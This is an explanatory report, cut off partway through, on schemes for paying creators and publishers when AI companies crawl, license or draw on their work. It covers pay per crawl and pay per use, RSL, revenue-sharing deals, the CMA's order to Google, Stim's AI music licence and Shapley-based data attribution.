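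Findings differ on how much traffic publishers have lost. Digital Content Next, an association of large American publishers, found that its members' visits from Google fell by a median of 10 percent in May and June 2025 compared with a year earlier. Google responded in August that the total clicks it sent to websites had barely changed. Both claims could be true. Google also said that people were turning more to forums and videos, so publishers may have lost clicks to Reddit and YouTube.

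Small sites seem to have lost the most search traffic. Chartbeat, which measures news audiences, told Axios in March 2026 that visits from search had fallen over the previous two years by about 60 percent at sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, and by about 22 percent at sites with more than 100,000. The figures don't separate the effect of AI summaries from other changes at Google, such as new ranking rules.

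Cloudflare's figures need some care because the company sells a remedy for the problem they describe. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) reports that human traffic fell by as much as 40 percent within a year in some heavily crawled categories, but it gives no average or breakdown by size. It also reports that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human, but a few months earlier *The Great Divergence* (Weiss, 2026) put automated traffic at 30.5 percent.

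AI crawlers also take far more pages than search crawlers for each visitor they send. inblog's *Pay Per Crawl*, a marketing company's glossary entry based on Cloudflare data for early 2026, gives about 5 pages per visitor for Google, 1,300 for OpenAI and 24,000 for Anthropic. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody expected training crawls to bring visitors, and visits from chatbot apps don't always show where they came from. But site owners still have to serve all those pages, and training now accounts for 52 percent of the crawler requests whose purpose Cloudflare can identify, up from 22 percent in spring 2025.

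### Pay per crawl, request by request

In July 2025, Cloudflare began testing a way to charge for these requests, which it describes in *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025). A company that wants its crawler to buy pages first registers with Cloudflare and creates a pair of cryptographic keys, publishing one and keeping the other secret. The crawler signs each request with the secret key, and Cloudflare checks the signature against the published key, so another program can't run up charges in the crawler's name.

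The site's owner can let each crawler in free, charge it or block it. Suppose a local news site charges 1 cent a page. When a crawler requests an article, Cloudflare sends back the price and the code 402, which means "Payment Required". Web standards have reserved this code since the 1990s, but hardly anyone had used it. The crawler can either stop there or send the request again with an acceptance of the price.

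The crawler can also state in its first request the most it will pay. If its limit is 2 cents and the site's price is 1 cent, it gets the article at once and pays 1 cent. If the site charged 3 cents, the crawler would get a 402 response instead of the article. Cloudflare adds up the charges, bills the crawler's operator and passes the earnings to the site.

A crawler can't pay if its operator has no billing account, so charging it has the same effect as blocking it, except that the operator learns access is for sale. In August 2025, Cloudflare began letting sites include their own licensing terms in the 402 ("Payment Required") reply, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare expands 402 payment protocol for AI crawler communication*.

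Under Cloudflare's pay per crawl, a site owner sets one price for the whole site, so a crawler pays the same for a three-month investigation as for the contact page. The owner also cannot charge more for training than for retrieval. Pay per crawl has stayed small, and Cloudflare's sign-up page still describes it as a private test that sites and crawlers must apply to join.

### What a small site could earn

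A site's monthly income from pay per crawl is *N* × *s* × *p*, where *N* is the number of requests from AI crawlers, *s* is the share from crawlers willing to pay, and *p* is the price per page. Cloudflare's *Crawl pages*, a set of instructions for crawler operators, uses 1 cent in its examples, and Godberry Studios, a developer of scraping software, gives 1 cent as the minimum price. The table uses that price with invented numbers of requests.

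| Site | AI crawler requests a month | If all pay | If 10 percent pay | If 1 percent pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrator's portfolio | 2,000 | $20 | $2 | $0.20 |
| Local news site | 100,000 | $1,000 | $100 | $10 |
| Large publisher | 10 million | $100,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 |

If the news site has lost 20,000 visits a month, each worth 1 cent in advertising, it has lost $200 a month. To make up for that, it would need AI crawlers to pay for a fifth of their requests. The site could raise its price, but if it charged 5 cents a request and the paying share dropped from 10 percent to 1 percent, its income would fall from $100 to $50.

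One cent per page is a high price compared with what sites earned under the old exchange of crawling for search traffic. If a visitor is worth 1 cent and Google sends one for every 5 pages it crawls, the site earns 0.2 cents per page crawled. A large developer could still afford to pay a cent. Copying 3 billion pages, roughly what Common Crawl collects in a month, would cost $30 million, less than News Corp can earn from Meta in a year. Common Crawl itself and most university researchers could not pay that much.

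Crawlers that pay for each page would probably also make fewer requests. Conroy reports that more than half of the traffic from well-behaved crawlers goes to pages that haven't changed since the last visit, and payment would give crawlers a reason to stop fetching them. Cloudflare is working on signals that would show crawlers which pages are new. Its chief executive said in November 2026 that OpenAI was paying for such hints (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*). The signals save sites the cost of serving useless requests, but they would reduce the income of any site that charges by the crawl.

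A developer may need to crawl each page only once for training. At one cent per page, a photographer with 1,000 pictures on separate pages would earn $10 from each developer that crawled them all. That is more per picture than the median payment of 0.69 cents that Kneschke found from Shutterstock's fund, but each developer would pay her again only for new pictures.

Weiss and colleagues write that a market for content has emerged, but they don't say how much anyone has earned from pay per crawl. They also concede that licences are unlikely to replace all the income that sites have lost.

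### Really Simple Licensing

Pay per crawl works only for sites that use Cloudflare, but any site can publish its terms using Really Simple Licensing (RSL), an open standard. Eckart Walther, who helped create the RSS format that sites use to announce new articles, developed RSL with Doug Leeds, a former head of Ask.com. The RSL Collective told the British Parliament in *Written evidence (AIC0023)* that a site using the standard can stay visible in ordinary search while reserving or licensing its pages for training and AI summaries.

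The owner adds a line to robots.txt that directs crawlers to a licence file. The file lists the works it covers, the uses the owner permits and the payment for each. An owner can allow free use or ask for attribution, a subscription, a fee for each crawl or a fee each time an AI system uses a work in an answer. Tech Edition reports that owners can also embed the terms in books, videos and datasets. That could help an author whose e-book circulates on sites she doesn't control, if people who copy the file leave the terms in place and AI developers look for them.

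Most of the companies that have agreed to enforce RSL's terms are not the ones that would pay. *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news* (Veseling, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly, which deliver web pages on behalf of site owners, have agreed to use the standard when they check crawlers. The AI industry had said almost nothing about RSL when iRights.info's *Really Simple Licensing* reviewed its prospects, a few weeks after version 1.0 took effect in December 2025. A site that posts an RSL file can only ask crawlers to comply, unless it uses one of the three delivery companies or has another way to block them.

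Walther and Leeds also set up the RSL Collective, a non-profit that wants to negotiate with AI companies for all its members at once. The Reuters Institute describes it as an attempt to create a collecting society for news organisations worldwide. Joining is free, and members can leave after a month or make their own deals. John Boyden, the collective's head of partnerships, told publishers in April 2026 that compensation was "effectively zero" for the vast majority of them. He also valued the opportunity at $100 billion, about 150 times the total value of the public deals that Jia and colleagues could price.

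The collective had received no royalties by November 2025, according to the trade publication Digiday. In April Boyden said that its staff would be paid when publishers were and that they were impatient for this, so evidently no money had arrived by then.

Members can make separate deals, which makes the collective easy to join but reduces its leverage. Its best-known members may therefore make negotiations harder. Reddit has already licensed its archive to Google, and People Inc. has sold Meta unlimited access for a flat fee. A developer that has bought what it wants from the largest members can ignore the rest, since it loses little even if half the owners of similar works withdraw.

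Leeds expects AI companies to pay a percentage of revenue, with minimum thresholds similar to those at Spotify and Apple. Since 2024 Spotify has paid no recording royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams in a year. If the RSL Collective adopted a similar rule, a blog whose posts appeared in 900 answers a year would earn nothing. Without a threshold, the collective might spend more on sending the payment than the blog received.

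### Paying for use in an answer

Conroy calls crawling "a crude measure of value" because an AI company may fetch a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it. Suppose a crawler fetches an article once and a chatbot draws on it 5,000 times. The site earns 1 cent if it charges 1 cent per crawl, but $5 if it charges a tenth of a cent per use. If the crawler instead fetches the article 500 times and the chatbot never uses it, the site earns $5 by charging per crawl and nothing by charging per use.

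Cloudflare is therefore moving towards a scheme called Pay Per Use. Its first partners included the AI search companies Ceramic.ai and You.com. Ceramic lets publishers opt in and pays them when their content appears in its search results. It also shows them which questions led to their pages and how high those pages ranked, which could help a small site even if the payments are tiny. You.com's approach lets AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, buy individual pieces of premium content when they need them.

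Cloudflare's Pay Per Use entered a wider test on 30 September 2026. The company says in *Pay Per Use* (2026) that AI companies report when they have used a publisher's content, and that Cloudflare then handles the bills and payouts. Cloudflare can count crawls because every request passes through its network, but it can't see what an AI company does with a page afterwards. Publishers must trust the AI company's count, much as Shutterstock's contributors must trust Shutterstock's. An audit of the AI company's records could solve this, but a small site can't afford one and would need Cloudflare or a collective to arrange it.

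Another Cloudflare product, the Monetization Gateway, lets sites charge agents directly for web pages, datasets or software services. Buyers pay in stablecoins, digital tokens that hold a fixed value in an ordinary currency (Lohe, 2026, *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*). The gateway was still in a closed test in October (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*). Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) lists Ceramic and the investors' network Stocktwits among the first sellers, which charge for access to AI models, data feeds and software tools. Only sellers based in the United States can apply. Agents have to buy today's share prices from someone, but can usually find a recipe free on another site.

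### Perplexity and ProRata

Some AI search companies share revenue with publishers directly. Perplexity started a programme in 2024 that gave selected publishers part of the advertising revenue from answers that cited them. In August 2025 it announced a larger scheme based on Comet Plus, a subscription that costs $5 a month. Publishers receive 80 percent of the revenue, and Perplexity set aside an initial $42.5 million. It pays publishers when people visit their articles through its browser, when its answers cite the articles and when its agents use them.

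A $5 subscription leaves $4 a month for publishers. If a subscriber's questions draw on 400 articles a month and Perplexity divides the money equally among them, each use earns 1 cent. A local news site would need 100,000 uses a month to make $1,000.

ProRata, a start-up with its own AI search service, promises publishers half its revenue. Its software estimates how much of each answer came from each source and divides the money accordingly. Maher notes in *Collective Licensing Wants to Help Publishers Scrape Back Revenue From AI Companies* that the company was reportedly worth $130 million after the publisher of the *Daily Mail* invested in it. Neither the valuation nor the percentage promised measures what publishers have earned. Half the revenue of a service that makes $1 million a year is $500,000, while 1 percent of the revenue of one that makes $10 billion is $100 million. The largest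 AI companies have agreed to pay selected publishers, but not to share revenue with every site they use.

### Royalties from business systems

Small publishers are more likely to be paid by companies that build AI systems for their own staff. For example, a bank whose analysts ask a chatbot about a supplier wants reliable articles and proof that it is allowed to use them, neither of which it can get by scraping the web.

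Factiva, the Dow Jones database, has persuaded about 5,000 of its 30,000 publishers to license their articles for AI, according to Digiday's *AI royalties for small and midsize publishers*. Its software records each time a customer's system retrieves an article, and Factiva pays the publisher for each use. Customers also have to declare how they will use the material, and answering employees' questions and writing a research report count as separate uses. Emma O'Brian, who runs Factiva, wants specialist trade publishers, as well as large newspapers, to earn royalties.

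The Copyright Clearance Center, an American licensing company, has added AI to the licences it sells to businesses. It estimates use from surveys and samples, and pays publishers every six months. Sampling costs less than counting every use, but a newsletter that few customers read may not appear in a sample.

None of these organisations says how much a small publisher typically receives for AI use. The closest figure is from Publishers' Licensing Services, a British collecting society, which pays its members an average of just over £10,000 a year and keeps just over 5 percent of the money it handles. The payments are for ordinary copying by businesses and universities. Members include large companies such as Thomson Reuters, so a typical small member probably gets much less than the average.

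Business systems suit publishers that cover a specialist subject, publish regularly and keep their pages behind a paywall. A magazine about greenhouse equipment may do well, because a company building an AI model for horticulture has few other sources. These customers are unlikely to look for work by an illustrator or a personal blogger.

### Crawlers that ignore the terms

Many crawlers ignore robots.txt. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies of how crawlers behave. One found that compliance falls as the instructions become stricter, and that many bots rarely check the file. Other bots disguise themselves as crawlers that the site allows. Researchers also found that CommonPool, a large public dataset for training image models, contains hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices.

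Blocking by a company such as Cloudflare works better than robots.txt because the crawler never receives the page. Cryptographic signatures stop one crawler from using another's name, but they don't help detect a program posing as a person using a browser. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using this disguise on sites that had blocked its declared crawlers. Perplexity denied it and said Cloudflare had mistaken another service's traffic for Perplexity's. A small site has no way to settle such a dispute.

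A payment requirement may strengthen a site's legal claim even when a crawler gets around it. If the EU's judges follow the Advocate General's advice on paywalls in *Like Company v Google*, a site that answers crawlers with a 402 code may have a stronger claim than one that leaves its pages open. No court has yet decided whether a 402 code counts as a paywall.

Blocking or charging crawlers doesn't affect copies that are already elsewhere. Hutiri and colleagues point out that an owner can't find and opt out every copy of a work, and often doesn't control the robots.txt file of the site that shows it. A photographer can block crawlers from her own website while her pictures remain on her clients' sites, on Pinterest and in old Common Crawl archives. Developers can also train new models on text or images that an older model produced, and nobody can then trace the original.

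Hutiri and colleagues, who work at Sony's AI research company, propose checking permissions when somebody uses the model. If a user asked for a song in a particular musician's style, the system would look up whether the musician allowed it and on what terms. This could work for a musician whom users name, but it would do little for a photographer from whose pictures a model learned what lighthouses look like, because users can ask for a lighthouse without naming her.

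### Google's search crawler

Site owners have the least freedom with Google, which by Cloudflare's figures supplies about 88 percent of the visits that sites get from other services. Most leading AI companies use separate crawlers for search and for training, but Google uses its main crawler, Googlebot, for both search results and the AI summaries that appear above them. Blocking Googlebot to keep a site out of the summaries therefore also removes it from the search results. A setting called Google-Extended keeps pages out of the training of Google's other AI products, but it doesn't cover the summaries.

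On 3 June 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to give website owners more control over how it uses their content in AI. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) says Google must let owners keep their pages out of AI summaries, and out of the training and fine-tuning of the models behind them, without losing their place in ordinary search results. Owners can do this for a single page or a whole section of a site. Google must also credit its sources clearly and show owners how users respond to their content in AI features. The order covers individual bloggers as well as large organisations such as the BBC, because the CMA counts anyone who makes content available on the web as a publisher.

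Google has nine months to comply, until early March 2027, but the CMA expects important parts to be ready sooner. Google will offer the controls worldwide, according to *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026).

Several publishers asked the CMA to make Google run a separate crawler for AI, so they could see what Google was taking and block it themselves. The CMA decided that better controls would achieve the same aim at a lower cost. Googlebot accounted for about half of all web crawling in May 2025, and the CMA reasoned that the small cost to each site of serving a second crawler would add up across the web.

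A site owner who uses the new controls may gain little. Suppose people search 1,000 times for how to prune roses, and Google's summary draws on several gardening blogs. At the rates Pew found, they click an ordinary result about 80 times and a link in the summary about 10 times. Without a summary, they might have clicked an ordinary result 150 times. If one blog opts out, Google can write much the same summary from the others, so the blog still competes for only the 80 clicks and loses its chance at the 10 from the summary. It would gain only if so many gardening sites opted out that Google could no longer write a useful answer.

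The CMA hopes the controls will help publishers negotiate payment. This is plausible for a newspaper with exclusive reporting, but Google has no reason to negotiate with one gardening blog. The order doesn't require Google to pay anyone, though the CMA says it may propose further measures to ensure "a fair exchange of value".

In December 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Google pays publishers too little for its AI summaries or sets unfair conditions for staying out of them, as DW reported. In a separate decision, the Commission found against Google for favouring its own services in search. The European Publishers Council, a group of large media companies, welcomed that decision in *Leading European publishers welcome European Commission’s DMA decision against Google* and noted that Google had proposed to apply the same principles to its AI features.

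### Who opts out

Large sites use opt-outs far more than small ones. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, found that sites had since used robots.txt to fully restrict AI crawlers' access to about 5 percent of the text in the C4 dataset. For text from the dataset's largest and best-maintained sources, the share was about 28 percent. Hutiri and colleagues cite a later study that found restrictions especially common among news and finance sites.

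These owners have technical staff, and some have content that AI companies will pay for. Reddit can block crawlers from billions of comments, then charge Google for access. An illustrator who blocks crawlers from her portfolio withholds a few hundred pictures, too few to matter to any developer, and she may worry that fewer clients will find her. This helps explain the very low opt-out rate that Peukert estimated for the LAION data.

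Cloudflare is changing this by setting defaults for its customers. Since July 2025 it has blocked training crawlers on all new domains unless the owner decides otherwise. *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company announced that from 15 September it would also block them by default on pages with advertisements. *Cloudflare Empowers the Agentic Internet*, a page from Softprom, which distributes Cloudflare's products, adds that the new defaults also block crawlers used for both search and AI. Weiss and colleagues put Google's crawler in that category, so an owner who depends on Google may want to check how the setting treats Googlebot.

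A default of this kind protects owners who have never heard of robots.txt. But it doesn't pay them, and if most small sites stay closed to crawlers, a developer can keep using its old copies and buy new material from the large publishers that are already selling.

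## Royalties based on each work's measured influence

An illustrator who charges for crawling earns nothing from pictures that a developer copied years ago. A royalty on the finished model's income could cover those pictures too, if someone could work out whose work the model relied on. Computer scientists call this data attribution: estimating how much each training work contributed to a model or to one of its outputs. With good estimates, the photographer who took the only clear picture of a rare beetle would earn something each time a user generated an image of that beetle. Attribution is much harder for training works than for the pages behind a search answer, because a retrieval system can record which pages it fetched.

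### Stim's licence for AI music

Stim, the Swedish collecting society for songwriters, composers and music publishers, made attribution part of a licence in September 2025. Any AI company that meets Stim's criteria can take the licence, according to *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence*, an announcement on the website of CISAC, the international confederation of such societies. The first to sign was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users make cover versions and AI-generated songs.

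A licensee pays a fixed fee for each training, a share of what users pay for the AI service, and a share of what the generated songs earn elsewhere, for instance on streaming services, according to *STIM and GenAI Licensing*, a set of slides by Stim's head of business development (Gozzi, 2025). The slides give no amounts or percentages. According to Stim's *License for AI services*, a developer needs a new licence to retrain its model. The developer must also label the output as AI-generated and keep it from reducing the royalties of ordinary music.

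Stim divides the training fee equally among all the works in the licence, but wants to divide the income from generated songs according to how much each work influenced them. Licensees must therefore have an approved company, such as the start-up Sureel, analyse the songs their users generate and estimate which recordings influenced them and how much. Licensees send Stim these analyses every month. Stim calls attribution "relatively new and untested", and where the results aren't reliable, it will divide the money according to how the works were used in training.

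Suppose, with invented numbers, that the licence covers 1,000 songs and the training fee is 100,000 kronor, so each song earns 100 kronor. If the generated music then brings in another 50,000 kronor and the analysis credits one song with 2 percent of the influence, that song earns 1,000 kronor more, compared with 50 under an equal split. A mistake in the analysis could therefore cost a songwriter most of her income from the licence.

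Stim argues that it should be able to charge for outputs because the value of the training songs persists in everything the model produces. A court might disagree, since copyright protects a particular melody or lyric but not a general style, and many generated songs copy no recognisable passage. Licensees pay the output shares because their contracts require it.

The first version of the licence covers very little music. Stim asked selected rightsholders individually, starting with recordings from Cora Music, and included only those who agreed. They had to control both the song and the recording, which rules out a songwriter whose label owns the recording, unless the label agrees too. In May 2026 Stim's members voted to widen access. Since 1 June, any member has been able to offer songs for future AI licences, but must approve each one separately, according to Stim (2026). Members' songs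 are excluded unless they give this approval.

Songfox is the only licensee named in Stim's launch statement and licence pages, which include no figures for songwriters' earnings. The overview of Stim's *Annual report 2025* describes the launch but doesn't include any income from it. According to the overview, Stim paid 2,658 million kronor to 78,134 members in 2025, an average of about 34,000 kronor, and its costs came to 10.6 percent of revenue. Because Stim already has a system for paying members, adding a few kronor of AI money to an existing payment costs little.

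SOCAN, a Canadian society with more than 200,000 members, is trying something similar. In July 2026 it agreed to list the start-up Musical AI as an approved attribution company and to test its system for recording creators' consent, according to ArtistDirect's *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music* (2026). The agreement covers tools for measuring influence and recording consent, but developers still have to agree to pay.

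Stim promised "neutral, third-party attribution technology" in its launch statement. Nine months later, in June 2026, Warner Music Group agreed to buy Sureel, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI*. Warner says Sureel will continue as a standalone platform, and nobody has shown that its results favour anyone. But if a licence ever covers both Warner's songs and a Swedish independent's, a company Warner owns will measure the share due to each.

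### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

Before anyone can measure a work's contribution, they have to define it. The simplest definition is the leave-one-out value, which is the amount the model would lose if that one work were missing. If *N* is the full set of works and *v*(*S*) is the value of a model trained on a set *S*, the leave-one-out value of work *i* is:

*v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*)

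Suppose a developer trains on three works. A and B are equally good pictures of the same lighthouse, and they bring in $10 whether the developer has one or both. C shows something else and always adds $10, so the full set is worth $20. Without A, the developer still has B and loses nothing, so A's leave-one-out value is zero. B's is also zero, and C's is $10. If the developer paid these amounts, the two lighthouse photographers would get nothing, even though the developer would lose $10 if it had neither picture.

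The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, avoids this. It is the amount a work contributes when the works are added one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| A, C, B | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| B, A, C | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| B, C, A | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| C, A, B | $10 | $0 | $10 |
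| C, B, A | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| **Average** | **$5** | **$5** | **$10** |

The payments now add up to the full $20. For *n* works, the formula is:

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of works that doesn't include *i*, and |*S*| is the number of works in the set. The last bracket is the value *i* adds to *S*. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the works in *S* come before *i*. For A, the sets are the empty set, B alone, C alone, and B with C, so its value is ⅓ × $10 + ⅙ × $0 + ⅙ × $10 + ⅓ × $0 = $5.

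In the earlier example of 100 million similar works together worth $800 million, losing one work cost the developer 43 cents, but the average value was $8. The Shapley value gives each work $8, because identical works always get equal shares and the shares add up to the total.

That total leaves out the developer, whose engineers and computers also helped create the value. If the developer counts as a fourth contributor, without whom the three works earn nothing, the same formula gives the developer $11.67, C $5, and A and B $1.67 each. The creators' combined share drops from $20 to $8.33, so a developer and a photographer could both accept the Shapley value and still disagree about who belongs in the calculation.

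Creators could also exploit the formula by uploading duplicates. If A's owner adds a second copy of the lighthouse picture, the $10 is split among three interchangeable works, and she gets $6.67 instead of $5. Counting all of one person's works as a single entry prevents this, if someone can tell which works are hers.

### A royalty share for each output

Jiachen Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, propose using Shapley values to divide the income from each output of a generative model. Generative models assign probabilities to possible outputs, so they define *v*(*S*) as the logarithm of the probability that a model trained only on the works in *S* would produce a given picture. Each owner's royalty share is her Shapley value divided by the sum of all owners' Shapley values.

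Suppose a model trained on neither of two painters' works has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a certain picture. Adding the first painter's works makes the picture 1,000 times as likely, and adding the second's makes it 10 times as likely, regardless of which is added first. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the first painter adds 3 and the second adds 1. If the picture earns 10 cents in royalties, the first painter gets 7.5 cents and the second gets 2.5 cents.

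Wang and colleagues tested the scheme on image generators trained on small groups of paintings and logos. When they requested a picture in one painter's style, that painter's works received the largest share. This was an easy test because the request identified the painter, which a request for a lighthouse in the rain would not do.

The exact calculation requires training a separate model for every possible combination of owners, or 2ⁿ models for *n* owners. That means 16 models for four owners, about 4.2 million for 22, and more than 10³⁰ for 100. LAION-5B includes works by far more than 100 owners. Developers could instead train models for a random sample of combinations, but even a few thousand training runs would be far too expensive for a large model. Any practical scheme therefore has to estimate influence from a model that already exists.

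### How accurate attribution must be

Estimates of this kind contain errors, and a musician whose royalties depend on them bears the risk. *What's a Credit Worth?* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows when she should prefer a flat fee.

In the model, a music platform pays each creator *f* + *ρ* × *â* × *π*, where *f* is a fixed fee, *ρ* is the royalty rate, *â* is the measured contribution of the creator's whole catalogue, and *π* is the platform's revenue. *α* measures how much creators dislike unpredictable income. A musician who has to pay rent may prefer a guaranteed $900 to a royalty that is equally likely to be nothing or $2,000, even though the royalty averages $1,000.

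The quality of the measurement is defined as its informativeness, *I* = Cov(*â*, *a*\*) / Var(*â*), where *â* is the measured contribution and *a*\* is the true one. *I* is the average rise in the true contribution when the measured one rises by one unit. With ordinary random errors, it runs from 0 for a useless measurement to 1 for a perfect one. Zhang and colleagues recommend a royalty rate of *I*/*α*, limited to between 0 and 100 percent, plus a fixed fee that covers whatever else the creator needs to accept the contract. For a creator whose *α* is 2, a perfect measurement gives a royalty rate of 50 percent.

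The researchers then tested how well two current methods, EKFAC and D-TRAK, estimate each artist's contribution. Both are fast because they don't require retraining the model. For comparison, the researchers trained an audio generator, Stable Audio Open, further on the catalogues of 22 artists, then repeated the training 22 times, leaving out a different artist each time. They used the change in how well the model could account for each of 200 generated clips as the measure of that artist's true contribution, and compared it with the two methods' estimates.

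Both methods detected a real but weak signal. They ranked the artists about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of about 1,000, so a platform that paid in proportion to the raw scores would pay very different sums depending on which method it used. EKFAC's scores ran in the wrong direction for 6 of the 22 artists, and D-TRAK's for 3. At most one artist had a contribution measured precisely enough for royalties to be better than a flat fee, and at *α* = 2 none did. A second test, with 100 artists and a model that writes melodies and chords, gave the same result for two other methods.

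The typical artist's signal was about a twentieth as strong as the noise. For a signal that weak, the formula gives an informativeness of about 0.05 and a royalty rate of 2.4 percent at *α* = 2. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the signal would have to be 25 to 40 times as strong relative to the noise to recover half the benefit of perfect attribution.

In the model, a platform that cares only about profit should pay a flat fee even when attribution is perfect, because it would have to pay musicians extra to accept a fluctuating income. The recommended royalty rate applies only if the platform, or a regulator, also wants payment to follow contribution for its own sake. Even then, the tests show that current measurements are too poor to support much of a royalty.

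A flat fee may also be small. The profit-seeking platform pays the musician just enough to persuade her to sign, which is what she could earn without the licence. As AI-generated music draws away her listeners, she could earn less without the licence, so the platform can offer a lower fee.

The study's relevance to Stim is limited because it didn't test Sureel's or Musical AI's software, which might do better. It also judged methods against leave-one-out values, which give little or no credit to interchangeable works. Two folk singers with nearly identical styles could each show a contribution close to zero, and a method that split the credit between them, as a Shapley value would, would look wrong by this standard. Still, the results support Stim's decision to divide the training fee equally and to keep a fallback for the rest.

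Zhang and colleagues show that when all creators are paid equally under a single contract, those with the best alternatives leave first, and they are often the most distinctive and the hardest to replace. In their model, creators who can alter their own scores also gain by making them look steadier than they are, because creators value steady income more. No royalty contract of this type can prevent this, so the researchers want someone other than the creators to control or audit the measurement. They count record labels as creators, so an arrangement like Warner's purchase of Sureel would need an outside auditor.

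Better attribution would change how the money is divided without increasing the total. The music generator Suno has reported annual recurring revenue of $300 million. If it paid a hypothetical 10 percent of that for training on a hypothetical 30 million recordings, the average recording would earn $1 a year. Accurate measurement might raise one singer's payment from $1 to $50, but the extra $49 would come from the payments for other people's recordings.

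### Attribution for text and images

Researchers have made attribution much faster for text and images, but this hasn't solved the problem of turning influence into payments. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for LLM Pretraining*, Chang and colleagues (2024) searched more than 160 billion tokens for the passages that most influenced the answers of a language model with 8 billion parameters. Their method was the best at finding passages that changed the model's answers, but an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the relevant fact. A reporter who broke a story might therefore get less credit than the writer of an unrelated article that happened to push the model towards the right words.

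OLMoTrace, a tool the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes the simpler approach of looking for word-for-word matches between a chatbot's answer and its training text. It can search trillions of tokens in seconds. A writer can easily check a match, but it doesn't prove that her text influenced the answer, since the same phrase may appear on many other pages. The tool also misses cases where the model has paraphrased a writer's ideas.

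Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues' *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) describes a quick way to find the training pictures that most influenced a generated one. The researchers started with a slow method, which makes a model unlearn the generated picture and checks which training pictures the model then handles worse. They then trained a second program to imitate the results. It can search the images behind Stable Diffusion in a few seconds, 2,500 to 400,000 times as fast as earlier methods, and list the most influential ones. A royalty scheme would also need rules for how much the first picture on the list should earn compared with the thousandth, and what to pay for the millions of others that each had a tiny effect.

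A work's influence on a model can be measured accurately, but this takes a lot of computation. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) predicted almost exactly how a model's behaviour would change if they removed some of its training data. Their method has to work back through the whole training run for each output it analyses. Gozzi's slides cite a report that the music generator Udio produces ten songs a second, or 864,000 a day. A royalty scheme could analyse only a tiny sample of them this way, and the sample might never include a song influenced by a little-known musician's work.

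### Records of what developers used

These methods can credit a work only if someone knows that it was in the training data and who owns it. Stim knows both from the start because it licenses a list of songs with standard identification numbers. For work scraped from the web, creators depend on what developers disclose.

The EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, although models already on the market have until August 2027. Under the European Commission's template, developers must name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies need to list only the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For a dataset like C4, which has 15 million sites, the 10 percent rule would produce a list of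 1.5 million. That list might include a busy blog but probably not a small portfolio site. An illustrator who posts on DeviantArt could learn that a developer had scraped the site, but not whether it had taken her drawings.

California has required developers to post a general description of their training data since January 2026, including whether it contains copyrighted material. Assembly Bill 412, which Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, would go further by requiring developers to document the registered works they used in training and answer owners who ask about their own works. The Assembly passed the bill in 2025, but it stalled in the Senate that July and became a two-year bill, which gave senators until the end of August 2026 to pass it.

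The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, objected that developers could not comply. The Copyright Office has no searchable collection of all registered works that developers could check their data against, and pictures on the web seldom carry a registration number. The group also warned that the burden would fall hardest on small developers and strengthen the largest AI companies.

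The objection is convincing against a duty to identify every registered work in advance, but weaker against a duty to answer requests, because the owner can supply the picture and the developer only has to search for it. Spawning, the company behind the public-domain dataset PD12M, has offered a website that searches LAION's images this way since 2022. Cropped or altered copies would make some answers uncertain, and a developer that had deleted its training data could not search it.

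Even a workable version of the bill would leave out most people who post their work online because, like Anthropic's settlement, it covers only registered works.

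## Collective licences in Britain and the Nordic countries

Registered works are easier to pay for because the owner's name is already on record. In many countries, collecting societies keep these records for creators and use them to share out licence fees. Composers formed some of the earliest societies in the 19th century because no composer could visit every hall that played their music. British and Nordic societies now want to license AI training in the same way. The British licence has no announced buyer. Nordic laws can extend a licence to creators who never joined a society, but EU rules limit how these laws can be used for AI.

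### How a collecting society works

If 20 AI developers each wanted to use the work of 130,000 writers and dealt with every writer directly, they would need 2.6 million agreements. With a collecting society, each writer and each developer would sign once, so 130,020 agreements would be enough. Gervais and Finlay (2026) argue in *Collective Management* that when negotiating costs more than the use is worth, people either give up the use or copy without paying, and that a society makes payment possible by cutting this cost. The Copyright Clearance Center, which itself sells collective licences, hosts their paper.

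A collecting society can license only the rights covered by its mandate, the authority its members give it. British writers give this mandate to the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS). The mandate looks broad, but ALCS consults writers' organisations before extending a licence to new uses, according to its *Plain english mandate 2024* (2026). ALCS works through the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), which sells licences to companies, schools and public bodies. CLA belongs to ALCS, Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS) and two societies for visual artists, DACS and PICSEL.

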